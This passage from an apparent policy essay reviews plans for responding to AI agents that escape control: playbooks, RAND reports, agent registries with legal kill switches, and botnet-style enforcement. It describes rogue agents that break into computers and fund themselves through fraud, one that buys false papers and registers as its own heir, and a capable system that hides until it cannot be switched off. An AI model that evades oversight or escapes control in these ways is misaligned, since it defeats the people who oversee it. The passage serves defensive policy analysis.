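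The other plans focus more on preparation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation Apollo Research, grades losses of control by severity and duration. It proposes limiting where companies use AI systems, what tools the systems have and what permissions they receive. This would help with agents that have a responsible operator to set the limits, but someone who intends to let an agent loose won't set any.

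*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, urges governments to help protect model weights from theft and developers to build a stronger safety culture. Protecting weights would keep more capable models out of circulation, but it has no effect on weights that a company has already published. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response.

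Such practice is useful because so few officials have experience of the problem. In early 2025, before any of the break-ins, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures and found limited optimism about them (*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026).

The February 2025 version of China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

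These plans mostly concern catastrophes, while the first self-funding agents may be closer to a nuisance. Gruetzemacher describes a "swarm" of agents that are individually unsophisticated but hard to eradicate because there are so many of them. His rule is that officials should take a step only if the agents are doing about as much damage as the step would cause. If such a swarm funded itself through petty fraud, officials couldn't justify shutting down a region's data centres. They would need something like the work that Dutch police and Shadowserver do against botnets, finding machines and notifying hosts month after month. None of the plans covers who would pay for this.

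Gruetzemacher acknowledges as a limitation that he doesn't cover how to detect an incident and confirm that it is real. The 2026 incidents suggest that defenders are weakest at this. He thinks a capable system is easiest to stop soon after it becomes independent, before it has spread. If companies take weeks to notice their own agents, they could miss that period.

### Registering agents

Several proposals would require every agent to have an owner on record. Blycha and colleagues want a public registry that links each agent to at least one identifiable person or company. Software would check an agent's authority before each action, and the owner or the authorities could withdraw it, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal kill switch. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent has permission to enter a computer system but not who is legally responsible for it, a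 problem they call the "legal attribution gap".

Registration would be most useful for agents whose owners mean well. If an owner died or a company closed, the registry would show that nobody was responsible for the agent, and hosts could suspend it until somebody took it over. Registration would also have helped Hugging Face if OpenAI's agents had carried identification.

An agent that breaks into computers is unlikely to register, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the registry system among its limits. A registry can affect those agents only if banks, hosts and marketplaces refuse to deal with unregistered ones. It would then work much like an identity check and have the same weakness, since one host that ignores the rule may be enough to keep an agent running.

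Hu and Fangting invented a technical standard for a registry, dated 2035, and looked for ways people might cheat it. The standard requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the agent passes to the heir or to somebody the community elects. Thieves could take agents by bribing witnesses to report a living owner dead. A rule that transfers valuable property automatically at death could even encourage murder. More checks would prevent some of this, but each requires another trusted institution.

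In the final fictional scenario, an agent buys false identity papers, hires people to pass the tests that check for a human, and registers itself as its own heir. Its paperwork is perfect, even though the owner doesn't exist. The problem is plausible because company registries already list many owners who exist only on paper. A registry would need staff to check that owners are real, at least for agents that control a lot of money or computing power.

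### What if the agent is much more capable?

The comparison with botnets has a serious weakness because Conficker couldn't generate its own plan for getting around the registries, and its author was one person or a small group with limited time. A highly capable AI system could study all these enforcement methods, prepare for them and perhaps persuade people to help. It might stay quiet until it no longer needed hosts that could switch it off. Gruetzemacher notes that many people have neglected response planning because they assume nobody could manage a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human.

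He replies that defenders don't have to outsmart it. Even a superintelligent system needs processors, networks and electricity, and it can't break the laws of physics or mathematics. He suggests, for example, that power stations keep a physical off switch that no computer can override, and that robots stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Such measures would force the system to rely on less certain methods, such as manipulating people, where it might fail or be detected.

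This is a good argument for building such controls now, but it gives little indication of how well today's controls would work. Gruetzemacher's examples depend on currently secure systems withstanding a superintelligent attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were far from superintelligent, found previously unknown flaws in ordinary software. Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher, has proposed using another AI to hunt down a rogue one. Gruetzemacher points out that the hunter would probably need to be as free of restrictions as its target, in which case somebody would have to be able to stop the hunter too.

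The comparison works much better for less capable agents, because they need money, accounts and computing power from identifiable companies, and they make mistakes. Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-funding agents rarer but can't rule them out, and that even a few could do a lot of damage. That is probably right, but making them rare would still be very valuable. Enforcers never eliminated botnets either, but some people lost less money because Emotet was gone for ten months.
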